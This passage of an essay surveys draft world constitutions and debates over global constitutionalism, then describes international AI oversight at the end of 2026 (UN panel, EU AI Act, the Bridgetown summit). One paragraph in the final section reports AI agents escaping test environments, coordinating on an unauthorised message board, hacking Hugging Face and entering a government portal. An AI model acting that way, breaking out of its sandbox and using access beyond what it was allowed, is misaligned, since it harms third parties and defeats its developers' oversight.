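Other authors have drafted constitutions for the world. The first well-known attempt after the Second World War came from the University of Chicago, where scientists had built the first nuclear reactor. Robert Hutchins, the university's chancellor, chaired the Committee to Frame a World Constitution, and the Italian-born writer Giuseppe Antonio Borgese was its secretary. The committee published its *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* in 1948. The draft would have created a federal world republic with a president and a Tribune of the People, who would defend minorities. It also declared earth, water, air and energy to be the common property of humanity.

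In *World Peace Through World Law* (1958), Grenville Clark, a New York lawyer, and Louis Sohn, a Harvard professor, went through the UN Charter article by article and proposed new wording. They focused almost entirely on abolishing war, so their draft gave the UN strong powers over armaments but left most other matters to states.

A private group, the World Constitution and Parliament Association, wrote the Constitution for the Federation of Earth, adopted it at Innsbruck in 1977 and revised it in 1991. Since 1982 the constitution's supporters have held sessions of a "Provisional World Parliament" and passed what they call world legislation, which no government treats as law.

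Luigi Ferrajoli, an Italian legal philosopher, published a draft world constitution of 100 articles in his book *Per una Costituzione della Terra* (2022). He distinguishes institutions of government, which make political choices and need elections to justify them, from institutions of guarantee, such as courts and health services, which fulfil rights that people already have. States would keep most functions of government. The new global institutions would mostly provide guarantees, so he thinks they don't need a world electorate.

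The Global Governance Forum's Second Charter, like Clark and Sohn's book, is a rewritten UN Charter. *Perfil* describes, without naming it, a reform plan launched in 2023 that appears to be this one. That plan would keep the five permanent members of the Security Council but expand the council to 25 members. It would add a citizens' assembly in which no country could have fewer than two seats or more than a tenth of the total, and a new environmental council with 54 members. The two assemblies would elect the Secretary-General for a single seven-year term, so that he or she would not need to please governments to be reappointed.

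The table compares the main features of the five drafts. The last column is based on *Perfil*'s description, except for the entry into force, which follows from the Charter's rules.

| | Chicago committee (1948) | Clark and Sohn (1958) | Federation of Earth (1977, revised 1991) | Ferrajoli (2022) | Second Charter (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | A Council of 99, chosen by a popularly elected Convention | The General Assembly, with power to make binding laws on disarmament and peace | A Parliament with houses for peoples, nations and expert counsellors | A reformed General Assembly; most government stays with states | The General Assembly and a citizens' assembly of up to 600 |
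| Voting rule | One Convention delegate per million people | One to 30 representatives per state, by population; no veto | Majorities in the houses | No veto for permanent members | Four-fifths of the two assemblies can override a Council veto |
| Courts | A Grand Tribunal and a Supreme Court | Compulsory jurisdiction over disputes that threaten peace; UN courts to try individuals | A World Supreme Court with compulsory jurisdiction | A constitutional court that can annul unlawful acts | The International Court of Justice, with compulsory jurisdiction |
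| Rights | A declaration of duties and rights | A bill of rights that limits only the UN | A bill of rights and a list of social aims | A long catalogue, including health and education | A guaranteed place in the Charter for the Human Rights Council |
| Force | Federal armed forces under a Chamber of Guardians | Complete national disarmament and a UN Peace Force | Disarmament and a civilian world police | An end to national armies and a ban on weapons | Peace operations from regional bases |
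| Entry into force | A proposal for discussion; never put to a vote of states | Five-sixths of states with five-sixths of the world's people, including the twelve most populous states | In stages as countries join, with referendums | States would have to adopt it; none has | Two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent ones |

The drafts differ most on how to count people and states. Under the UN's rule of one state, one vote, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote in the General Assembly as India, with over 1.4 billion. The Chicago rule treats individuals equally. With today's population it would produce a Convention of more than 8,000 delegates, over a third of them from India and China. Clark and Sohn limited every state to 30 representatives, which gives both people and states a reason to accept the formula, though it is fair to neither. The citizens' assembly in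 the 2023 plan makes a similar compromise. None of these formulas is obviously right, and the choice between them will determine who wins many later votes.

Clark and Sohn's bill of rights protects people against the UN but not against their own governments. They presumably expected few governments to ratify a text that let outsiders judge how they treat their own citizens. A normative constitutionalist might find this omission hard to accept, but the bill directly addresses the problem in Kadi, where the power that needed limits was international.

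### Why write it down?

The simplest argument for a single text is that people could look up the rules, as they could in Hart's example of a list carved on a monument. International law has far more written rules than such a list, but lawyers still disagree about which norms count as *jus cogens* and whether any court may review the Security Council's decisions. One clause could settle the second question. With that clause, the judges in *Tadić* would not have had to infer their power of review from the nature of courts, and Libya would have known in 1992 whether it could challenge the Council's resolutions in court.

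A written clause settles only the disputes its drafters foresaw. The UN Charter already bans intervention in a state's domestic affairs, and the Security Council's reading of that ban has changed a great deal since 1945. Drafters also might not agree on clear wording. If governments at San Francisco had tried to settle whether the Council was accountable to a court, they might have agreed only on a vague formula, or on a clause that ruled out review. The Charter's silence on the question at least allowed the Yugoslavia tribunal to find that it had a power of review.

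A written text could also give the public a part in making the rules. Custom develops mainly through the conduct of governments and the opinions of lawyers, and most people never hear of it, but they can read a draft constitution, campaign against it and perhaps vote on it. In 2004, European Union governments signed a treaty establishing a constitution for Europe, which French and Dutch voters rejected in referendums the following year. The governments then put much of its content into the Lisbon Treaty of 2007, dropped the word "constitution", and in most countries ratified the new treaty without a referendum.

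Both supporters and opponents of a single written constitution can cite this example. Europeans got most of the institutional changes without a constitution, which suggests that the single text was unnecessary. But many voters resented getting by another route what they had rejected, and they had been able to reject it only because it was put to them openly as a constitution.

The third argument is that a written text helps small states by giving them something to cite against powerful ones. When rules grow out of practice, the states with the most ships, embassies and lawyers have the most influence on them. Article 109 is an example of a text being used this way, since campaigners still cite a sentence from 1945 against the permanent members. It also shows the limits of the argument, as does Article 27(3), which states had good reason to write and then mostly ignored. A text helps weak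 states when a court, an assembly or many other governments are prepared to insist on it.

### Kant's fear of despotism

The oldest objection to a world constitution is that it would create a government nobody could resist. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant preferred a world of separate states, even with the risk of war, to their absorption by one power that had outgrown the rest. He thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so such a power would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. He saw differences of language and religion partly as a protection, because they keep peoples apart.

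This passage is about a universal monarchy, which one state creates by overpowering the others, so at least some of Kant's fear does not apply to a federation that states join by agreement. Elsewhere in the same essay, he says that the rational course is for states to give up their lawless freedom and form a world republic, and that a league is only a substitute, needed because they refuse. Commentators still disagree over how to reconcile the two passages.

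Kant's argument about distance is also dated. He lived when an order from Madrid took months to reach Manila. A modern government can count votes, collect taxes and watch its citizens on the other side of the planet almost instantly. This makes a world government less likely to fall apart, which was Kant's second fear, and a bad one more likely to last.

One version of the objection does not depend on Kant's views about size. People who live under a tyrant today can sometimes flee to another country, and other governments can give them asylum, broadcast to them or refuse to trade with their oppressors. A world government might be unlikely to become tyrannical, but if it did, people would have nowhere to flee and no outside government could help undo the harm.

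Supporters reply that a world constitution need not create that kind of government. Clark and Sohn's plan would give the UN a short list of powers and leave the rest to states, and Habermas's three-level system has no world state. National federations such as Switzerland and Canada have also preserved their member units for more than 150 years.

The reply works well for Habermas but less well for the drafts that disarm every country. A force that could stop the American or Chinese army from rearming would be the strongest on earth, and only a written text would limit its use. Clark and Sohn knew this and restricted how many soldiers could come from any one country, so that no nation could easily take control of the force. But their system would still have required states to give up their means of resisting it before they had seen how it worked in practice. A text that lets states keep their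 armies avoids this danger but has less power over those states.

### The missing world people

Even a harmless constitution needs an author with the right to make it. The French priest and politician Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès gave the classic account of this right, known as constituent power, in *What Is the Third Estate?* (1789). He argued that the nation exists before the constitution and is not bound by it, because the constitution gets its authority from the nation. On this view, parliaments and courts have only the powers the people delegated to them.

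A people of this sort is hard to find at the global level. The Charter opens with "We the peoples of the United Nations", but its preamble ends with "our respective Governments" agreeing to it. Those governments did not represent most of humanity either. Bellion-Jourdan recalls that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled the plan at Yalta, and that most of the world was still under colonial rule. More than 140 of today's members were not among the 51 founders.

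The German constitutional judge Dieter Grimm made a similar objection to a European constitution in *Does Europe Need a Constitution?* (1995). He argued that a constitution in the full sense derives public power from the people who live under it, whereas the European treaties derived it from the member states. In his view, calling the treaties a constitution would promise a kind of democratic control that Europe could not provide without shared media, parties and public debate. His objection applies much more strongly to 193 states, many of which do not hold free elections, than to a dozen or so neighbouring democracies.

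Historians can reply that few peoples have behaved as Sieyès described. The 55 men who met in Philadelphia in 1787 wrote "We the People" in the name of a population that mostly could not vote on their work. A council of West German politicians wrote the Basic Law of 1949, and state parliaments approved it without a referendum. American occupation officials drafted much of Japan's constitution in about a week in 1946. Germans and Japanese now treat these texts as their own, so a people can apparently adopt a constitution gradually, by living under it and being able to change it.

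This is a good answer to the claim that a people must exist before it can have a constitution. But in each case there was already a country with functioning courts and officials, or at least a group of neighbouring states with a common language and recent history. People could get used to the new constitution because it had practical effects on their lives. Without these conditions, the Federation of Earth has attracted little public notice, although its drafters have claimed to act for humanity for almost fifty years.

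In his later writing on Europe, Habermas suggested that the same individuals could make a constitution in two roles, as future citizens of the larger body and as citizens of their existing states. They would have reason to keep their states, which already protect their freedoms, so the new constitution would not have to replace one people with another. Drafts with two chambers, one for states and one for citizens, reflect the same idea. At the Coalition's event in September 2025, Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, referred to a parliamentary assembly for the UN.

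Such an assembly would still need voters, and a government that rigs national elections would probably rig the election of its global deputies too. Requiring deputies to be freely elected would exclude China, among others. Ferrajoli's proposal avoids elections by limiting the global level to guaranteeing rights. But some of his guarantees would still require political decisions. A world health service with too few vaccines would have to decide who got them first, and people who agree that everyone has a right to health can disagree bitterly about that.

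### The veto over reform

The practical objection is that the five states with the most to lose can veto any revision of the Charter. Ryan accepts that no procedure removes this obstacle, but he points out that the gradual amendments some opponents of a conference prefer would each face the same veto under Article 108.

States that want a stronger world organisation could sign a new treaty instead of amending the UN Charter, and invite other states to join later. The United States adopted its constitution in a similar way. The Articles of Confederation required every state legislature to approve an amendment, but the Philadelphia convention of 1787 proposed a new constitution that would take effect among the first nine states to ratify it. In 1945 governments also founded the UN without amending the Covenant of the League of Nations, and they dissolved the League the following year.

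In both cases, though, the strongest members supported the new arrangement. Virginia, the most populous American state, ratified in 1788, and the United States, which had stayed out of the League, led the founding of the UN. A new world organisation without the United States, China and Russia could do useful work among its members, but it could not limit the states its founders most wanted to limit. Clark and Sohn seem to have understood this. They abolished the veto in the Security Council, but by requiring ratification by the twelve most populous states, they gave more countries than the Charter does the power to block their constitution.

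The choice between amendment and a separate treaty would also affect the hypothetical AI organisation, although these writers did not have it in mind. If its founders wrote it into the Charter, any permanent member could block its creation. If they used a separate treaty, willing states could start without the others, but under Article 103 their Charter obligations would prevail over their obligations to the organisation. The Security Council could then order them to disregard one of the organisation's decisions, and the organisation's treaty could not change that.

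## Critics of constitutional language beyond the state

Most lawyers who call parts of international law constitutional do not want anyone to draft a world constitution. Some critics still object to the word because they think it misleads people about what international institutions are. Others agree that these institutions need limits but would impose them differently.

### A people, final authority and force

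Kumm disagrees with the sceptics but puts their case well. They reserve the word "constitution" for a law that has a people behind it, no higher law, and officials who can enforce it, and they argue that nothing above the state fits. International lawyers can still use the word in a thinner sense, for law with some hierarchy and some rules about institutions. Kumm calls this constitutionalism with a "small c".

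Sceptics complain that audiences confuse the two senses. People who hear that international law has a constitution tend to assume that it is coherent, that states mostly obey it and that the officials who apply it have earned their authority. That authority is most doubtful where rules no longer depend on states' consent, which is also where constitutional language is most tempting. A judge who would never set aside a national statute in favour of a committee's guideline might do so if counsel persuaded her that the guideline was part of a world constitution. Sceptics also suspect international lawyers of using constitutional language to calm worries about their own discipline, as Dunoff did of writers on the WTO.

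Diggelmann and Altwicker (2008), in *Is There Something Like a Constitution of International Law?*, found contrary evidence for each trend that constitutionalists cite. They highly doubted the legality of NATO's 1999 bombing of Serbia, which many people had seen as a step towards an order based on human rights. No government tried to intervene in Chechnya, and in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq after claiming a right to preventive self-defence. The growing number of international rules does not show that a constitution is emerging either, since rules can multiply without forming a system. They concluded that the popularity of international constitutionalism had little to do with how much it explained, and that critics kept fairly quiet for fear of seeming old-fashioned.

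That fear did not last long. Kleinlein blamed the later turn against constitutional language mainly on American unilateralism after 2001, the Iraq war and the deadlock in the WTO's Doha trade talks. He also thought critics often refuted an exaggerated version of the constitutionalist argument.

Kumm accepts that nothing above the state matches the sceptics' picture of a constitution, but he denies that the picture is accurate even for states. Two friends could not create a supreme law by writing a document and declaring it supreme. Some constitutions contain no claim to supremacy, yet courts treat them as supreme. A constitution's authority must therefore come from outside its text. Sceptics trace that authority to the will of the people, but Kumm traces it to principles such as legality, fair procedure and respect for rights, which also require a state to consider the legitimate concerns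 of outsiders. If he is right, the same principles justify national and international law, and neither automatically takes precedence. He thinks supporters of a world state make the sceptics' mistake on a larger scale.

He also points to how courts rank treaties against domestic law. The US Constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land" but does not specify whether a treaty prevails over a later statute, so judges have to decide this from a general idea of how treaties and statutes relate. The constitutions of several European countries gave treaties only the rank of ordinary legislation, but judges there ranked European Union law higher.

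The American example partly supports the other side, though. Kumm notes that American lawyers settled on the rule that a later Act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty if Congress clearly meant it to, as a believer in national sovereignty would expect. His argument is stronger against the claim that every constitution expresses a people's will, which was hardly true of Japan's in 1946, than it is on final authority. Principles cannot decide a case by themselves, and most states have a court whose decision the losers obey and a procedure for changing the law if enough people dislike the result. Kumm accepts that some conflicts between national and international law would have no legal solution.

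The strength of the charge of unearned legitimacy depends largely on whether a writer claims that an international constitution exists or that it should. *Constitutionalism beyond the State*, an essay in the journal *Humanity*, treats the constitutionalization of the UN system as unfinished work, necessary because the Security Council now uses coercive power against individuals as well as states. Used this way, constitutional language draws attention to what the Council lacks. The sceptics have a better case against writers who say the UN Charter is already a constitution, since readers may take the description as praise.

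### Krisch and the last word

Kumm calls his view pluralist because it leaves some conflicts open, but he wants common principles to guide them. The German legal scholar Nico Krisch thinks this is still constitutionalism. His book *Beyond Constitutionalism* (2010) and his chapter *The case for pluralism in postnational law* develop an alternative with no common legal framework, in which national, European and global institutions would each decide on what terms to accept the others' decisions. Daniel Halberstam, a law professor at Michigan, sums up Krisch's position as politics, not law, governing relations between legal systems.

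The most common argument for a pluralist order, which Krisch develops but thinks insufficient on its own, is that every level of government has a good claim to decide and a serious defect. A national parliament is close to its voters but has little reason to listen to the foreigners its decisions affect. A global body could include everyone affected, but voters could hardly control it. If neither deserves the final say, the pluralist solution is to let each refuse the other's decisions and bargain over the result, since requiring agreement among so many participants would often produce deadlock. This resembles the checks and balances inside a state, except that no constitution stands above the institutions.

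Krisch also worries about freezing arrangements that will soon be out of date. Each American state has two senators, a rule that is almost impossible to change. In 1790 the most populous state had roughly thirteen times as many people as the least populous, and it now has nearly seventy times as many. International politics changes faster than that. The most powerful governments would have the most influence over any constitution written today, and Krisch expects them to use it to lock in their position. He accepts that Fassbender's reading of the Charter can help people criticise the veto, but thinks it does more to dignify an unequal institution.

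Krisch bases his own case mainly on what he calls public autonomy, the right of citizens to shape the political framework they live under, including which communities they belong to. Citizens' loyalties seem to be divided. In a 2003 survey, 54 percent of respondents in the European Union saw themselves as Europeans as well as citizens of their own countries. In a 2007 poll of sixteen countries, between 26 and 78 percent of respondents, depending on the country, wanted their country to be more willing to decide matters through the UN, even if it sometimes had to accept a policy that was not its first choice. These figures fit a world with several centres of authority better than one with a single centre, though Krisch warns against reading too much into them, and they do seem a thin basis for a theory of world order.

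Krisch uses *Kadi* to show that a clear ranking of laws can hurt individuals, since Kadi won only when the Court of Justice refused to put the UN Charter above European law. De Búrca (2010), in *The European Court of Justice and the International Legal Order After Kadi*, also reads the judgment as strongly pluralist but sees it as a sharp departure from the Union's usual openness to international law. Krisch is right about this case, though the content of the Charter hurt Kadi more than the existence of a hierarchy did. If the Charter had provided a right to a hearing and a court to enforce it, the same ranking would have helped him.

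### Who gains from unsettled rules

When nobody has settled which rule prevails, the side with more money, lawyers or soldiers can often decide the matter in practice. Krisch admits that his approach does not prevent this. He replies that a constitution written among very unequal states would reflect the same inequality and be harder to change. He thinks that the greater the inequality, the more likely weaker parties are to do better by keeping the rules open to challenge. He does not claim that this always holds, since powerful states sometimes make constitutional promises that others later use against them.

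One of his own examples shows both possibilities. He cites Balakrishnan Rajagopal, an Indian scholar who studied how social movements in India used several legal systems at once. Opponents of the Sardar Sarovar dam on the Narmada river took their campaign to the World Bank, whose independent review strongly criticised the project in 1992. India gave up the rest of the Bank's loan the following year. But in 2000 India's Supreme Court allowed construction to continue, and the government finished the dam. The World Bank had given the protesters another place to argue their case, but their success there did not help them in India.

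Open conflict between legal systems seems to help weak parties mainly when they can find a strong ally whose law differs from their opponent's. Kadi did better than villagers in the Narmada valley because the European Union was a large enough market for the Security Council to care what EU judges thought. The villagers had the World Bank as an ally only while India wanted the Bank's money.

Shaffer, in a review essay on Krisch's book, objects that the theory relies too heavily on European experience and is too radical for the rest of the world, where states remain central. He also thinks some hierarchy is occasionally better, depending on the context. This seems right, and AI is a likely example, although neither Shaffer nor Krisch discusses it in these works. If one country releases a frozen bank account, the sanctions become slightly less effective, but if its courts let a dangerous training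 run continue after the hypothetical AI organisation has suspended it, people everywhere could be harmed. Yet the same courts might be the only protection against a suspension ordered in bad faith.

### Administrative law without a constitution

Krisch also helped to found a more modest alternative. Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005), in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law*, argued that administrative law for global governance was growing largely unnoticed. Its supporters want any institution with regulatory power to announce its plans, let the people affected take part, publish its reasons and allow review of its decisions. Reformers can pursue these demands one institution at a time, without agreeing on a theory of world order.

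The approach also covers institutions that a study of founding treaties would miss. In a 2004 working paper, Kingsbury and colleagues included informal networks alongside the Security Council and the World Bank. One such network is the Basel Committee, through which national banking regulators agree on standards. It has no founding treaty, yet its rules influence how much capital banks hold in most of the world.

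A trade dispute from the 1990s shows what good procedure can achieve. The United States banned shrimp imports from countries that did not protect sea turtles in the way it required. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO, and in 1998 its Appellate Body accepted the aim of the ban but criticised American officials for turning countries down without a hearing, written reasons or an appeal. The United States changed its procedure, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised scheme against a challenge from Malaysia. Foreign governments had won the right to a fair hearing from an American agency, but the agency still decided whether their fishing methods were good enough.

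After the Narmada campaign, the World Bank created an Inspection Panel in 1993. People harmed by a project can complain to the Panel that the Bank broke its own policies. The Panel's first case concerned a large dam in Nepal, and the Bank withdrew from that project in 1995. The villagers who complained could be heard even though they had no vote at the Bank.

This approach mainly leaves out the question of who gave the body its power. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989, has about forty members but sets standards against money laundering for nearly every country. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks then become wary of customers there. Even if the Task Force gave each listed country notice, a hearing and full reasons, the country would still have had no say in whether the list should exist or who should write it. Krisch himself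 doubts that the Task Force deserves much deference, because it affects so many outsiders. Better procedure might even make its authority harder to challenge, which revives the sceptics' worry about unearned legitimacy.

The Indian international lawyer B. S. Chimni raised a related objection in 2005, arguing that procedural rights do little for poor countries if the rules themselves favour rich ones. A chance to comment on a draft food standard is also less useful to a ministry that cannot afford scientists to review it.

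Kingsbury (2005), in *The Administrative Law Frontier in Global Governance*, accepts that the role of administrative law varies by field, depending on whether states mainly want to coexist, have shared goals, or are giving way to a wider community that includes individuals. This is a sensible qualification, but it means that someone has to decide what a body is for and whom it serves before they can say what procedures it owes to whom. Constitutional theorists at least try to answer those first two questions.

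Supporters can reply that this is the attraction of the approach, because governments that would never agree on who should rule may still agree to publish reasons. Review can also establish whether a body has exceeded its mandate, though not whether anyone should have given it that mandate. The hypothetical AI organisation could owe a company notice and a hearing from its first day, but those duties would not help a government that the founders had left out of the negotiations.

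### Koskenniemi's mindset

The Finnish lawyer and former diplomat Martti Koskenniemi chaired the study group that played down the dangers of fragmentation in 2006. In *Constitutionalism as Mindset* (2007), he argued that constitutionalism should be understood as a way of thinking for people who work with law, and he distrusted the search for ideal institutions. He contrasted this way of thinking with a managerial mindset, which treats law as a tool for reaching goals that experts have already chosen. On the Security Council's sanctions committee, a manager would ask whether hearings made the sanctions less effective, while someone with a constitutional mindset would ask what right the committee had to take a person's money.

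Koskenniemi took from Kant the point that no rule can determine its own application. Even a perfect text would depend on the judgement of the officials who applied it, and they could apply it badly while following every clause. He also valued constitutional language because it lets people describe their suffering as a wrong that concerns everyone, where an expert might describe it as a technical problem.

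The obvious objection to Koskenniemi's approach is that good habits need institutions to make them effective. A conscientious diplomat on the sanctions committee in 2001 could have asked all the right questions and still had no procedure for showing Kadi the evidence. The judges in Luxembourg changed something because they could annul a regulation. The approach also gives little help to someone who has to draft a treaty to a deadline. But institutions also need good habits, as states' neglect of their duty to abstain under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter shows. Koskenniemi's argument is a good reason not to expect too much from institutional design, but it gives less support for abandoning it.

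### Whose constitution it would be

In *The Appeal of the Project of Global Constitutionalism to Public International Lawyers* (2012), Christine Schwöbel notes that advocates of global constitutionalism come mostly from liberal democracies, and that German lawyers form a noticeable group among them. She thinks they treat the constitutional ideas they know from home as the only ones with universal appeal. She worries that this hides, or even encourages, the exclusion of states and individuals that a few dominant powers already put at a disadvantage.

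Scholars who write from the perspective of formerly colonised countries draw on colonial history. In *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* (2005), Antony Anghie argued that European lawyers developed central doctrines of international law while justifying rule over non-European peoples. After the First World War, for example, the League of Nations supervised former German and Ottoman territories on the theory that their inhabitants could not yet govern themselves. People whose grandparents lived under that system have reason to distrust foreign experts who offer to supervise them according to universal standards. Chimni argued in 2004 that international institutions were becoming an "imperial global state" that served the interests of powerful states and transnational capital.

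An idea's origin does not determine whether it is right, and people from many countries have shaped liberal rights. Hansa Mehta, an Indian delegate, helped to change "all men" to "all human beings" in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. Governments in the global South have also proposed constitution-like texts. In December 1974 the UN General Assembly adopted the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, which Mexico had proposed, by 120 votes to six with ten abstentions. It affirmed the right of states to nationalise foreign property and to regulate multinational companies. The United States, Britain and West Germany were among the six opponents, and the charter had little practical effect.

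This episode supports Schwöbel more than it refutes her. She wants to keep constitutional language because she agrees with the Canadian philosopher James Tully that it is flexible enough to serve people who oppose domination. She complains that lawyers have chosen the inflexible version. But the 1974 text also shows a weakness in letting governments speak for the South. It protected states, and many of the governments that voted for it were dictatorships, whose prisoners had good reason to want the liberal rights that the critics associate with Europe.

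### The retreat since 2020

These arguments all developed while international institutions were gaining power, but since 2020 several governments have been leaving those institutions. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022, and Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights six months later. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced in September 2025 that they were leaving the International Criminal Court. The United States left the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Paris climate agreement in January 2026. Governments that stay have also become warier. The pandemic agreement that WHO members adopted in May 2025 explicitly gives the WHO secretariat no authority to dictate national laws or order lockdowns.

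In *Authoritarian International Law?* (2020), the American legal scholar Tom Ginsburg examined how authoritarian governments use treaties and regional organisations to help each other stay in power. If he is right, more international law need not mean more constitutionalism, at least in the normative sense. *Entangled Legalities Beyond the State* (2021), which Krisch edited, pays less attention than his earlier work to clashes between separate legal orders and more to how courts, companies and officials mix rules from several of them.

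The retreat is awkward for most of the critics too. Krisch's checks work only if each side wants something from the other, and a government that has withdrawn no longer needs to bargain. Administrative law cannot improve the procedures of a body that has lost its budget. The sceptics have got some of what they wanted, because more decisions now depend on national consent. But Kumm's point about outsiders has become harder to answer, since a country's emissions still affect people elsewhere after it leaves a climate treaty.

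Some of the weakest states have responded by making more use of international courts. Vanuatu, a Pacific country of some 300,000 people, led a campaign for an advisory opinion on climate change, and the General Assembly requested one by consensus in 2023. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice unanimously advised that states have duties to protect the climate under customary law as well as treaties. In the Court's view, a country that leaves the treaties is still bound by its customary duties, but Vanuatu has no way to enforce them.

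## International oversight of advanced AI at the end of 2026

No worldwide institution has the power to license, inspect or stop the training of an AI system. The UN has a scientific panel and an annual conference on AI, the European Union can take AI models off its own market, and the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI. During 2026 more governments came to want stronger international oversight, but the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, opposes it.

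Demand for international oversight grew after AI agents, which carry out computer tasks by themselves, got into outside systems while their developers were still testing them. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, coordinated on an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics portal, though a later review found that it had reached no sensitive personal data. Anthropic reported that its systems had reached other organisations' systems during evaluations after a configuration error gave them internet access. All of this happened before the systems reached customers, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the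 rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out, so rules that apply only once a company releases a product would have come too late.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the UN's two main AI bodies in a single resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. It publishes an annual summary of existing research that must be policy-relevant but "non-prescriptive", and it can also issue briefs on particular topics. The Secretary-General recommends members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

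The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners that lasts up to two days. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the second is due in New York in May 2027. Neither the Dialogue nor the panel may deal with military AI.

The Dialogue's chairs write a non-binding summary of each meeting. The chairs of the second meeting will also consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on technology that governments adopted in 2024. The Assembly will hold that review in the session that opens in September 2027, and may then decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. Some governments had wanted a firmer result. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and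 Global Dialogue*, one draft provided for an Assembly resolution on AI governance and the next for a negotiated declaration, but the final text includes neither. It has many rules about appointing experts and running meetings, but none that bind AI developers.

The United States objected even to this. The Assembly had adopted the resolution by consensus, but when it appointed the panel in February 2026, the American delegate asked for a recorded vote and called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 members did not vote.

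The panel only summarises research, but it can still influence governments. In June 2026 it warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. It released a preliminary report at the Geneva meeting, and *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) interprets that report as showing an urgent need for guardrails. In September the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face attack.

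The resolution gives the panel no right to demand information from developers, so it depends on what they choose to disclose. Its staff support has to come from the UN's existing resources and voluntary donations, including from companies. The UN has to make these donations public. The panel could run short of money, as the sanctions Ombudsperson did.

### Who can bind whom

If the Security Council decided that AI threatened international peace, it could presumably require states to supervise their developers, much as it required them to act against terrorist financing in 2001. On 23 September 2026, under France's presidency, it held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. France argued that AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would bring the subject within the Council's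 responsibilities. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States has a veto, so for now his objection rules out a binding resolution.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already imposes binding duties on companies that offer on the European market general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer then has to test the model, reduce the risks, guard it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, examine a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of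 worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Companies can challenge the Commission before the EU's courts, as Kadi did.

The Act mostly does not cover models still in development and not yet on the market. It would therefore have given the Commission little control over an American company's tests in the United States. *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), a post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, adds that the Act has not yet influenced other countries as much as its supporters hoped.

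The Council of Europe, whose human rights court sits in Strasbourg, drew up the first binding international treaty on AI and opened it for signature in September 2024. Parties must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States was among the first to sign, but a state is not bound until it ratifies the treaty. The treaty enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

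Its obligations are also fairly flexible. Each party can apply the principles directly to private companies or deal with companies in some other way, and it need not apply them to activities that protect its national security. The parties report to a conference, which has no power to inspect data centres, though it can embarrass a government.

Home governments have the most direct control over frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. The US government used that control in June, when its directive about foreign users led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. Its main agreement with the industry, however, is voluntary. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according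 to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as mainly self-regulation. No court could enforce the accord, though a company that ignored it might displease the president.

Four days earlier, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Axios gave the details, including plans for another exchange by November, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement referred simply to an AI dialogue. The arrangement lets each government warn the other but gives neither authority over the other's laboratories. It may still be the most useful of the voluntary agreements, because most frontier developers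 are in these two countries and, without a channel, an escaped agent could do a lot of damage before diplomats reached the right person.

Technical standards can become binding indirectly. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, issues recommendations that no state has to follow, but many states write them into their regulations. In July it started a group on identity and trust for AI agents, with the support of 54 governments, and one of its study groups increased its projects on agents from eight to 25 in a year. Standards from this work could define how to identify an agent, what records it must keep and how to suspend it. Governments would still have to decide who must comply and what happens to those who do not.

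### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. In his address, António Guterres, whose term as Secretary-General was to end in December, asked states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). However, the call he announced at the close was only for states to "begin discussions" on a framework, dpa-AFX reported.

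Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists what the framework would include:

- shared safety measures;
- common approaches to testing;
- clear safeguards and standards;
- basic requirements for transparency;
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models;
- help for each country in putting all this into practice.

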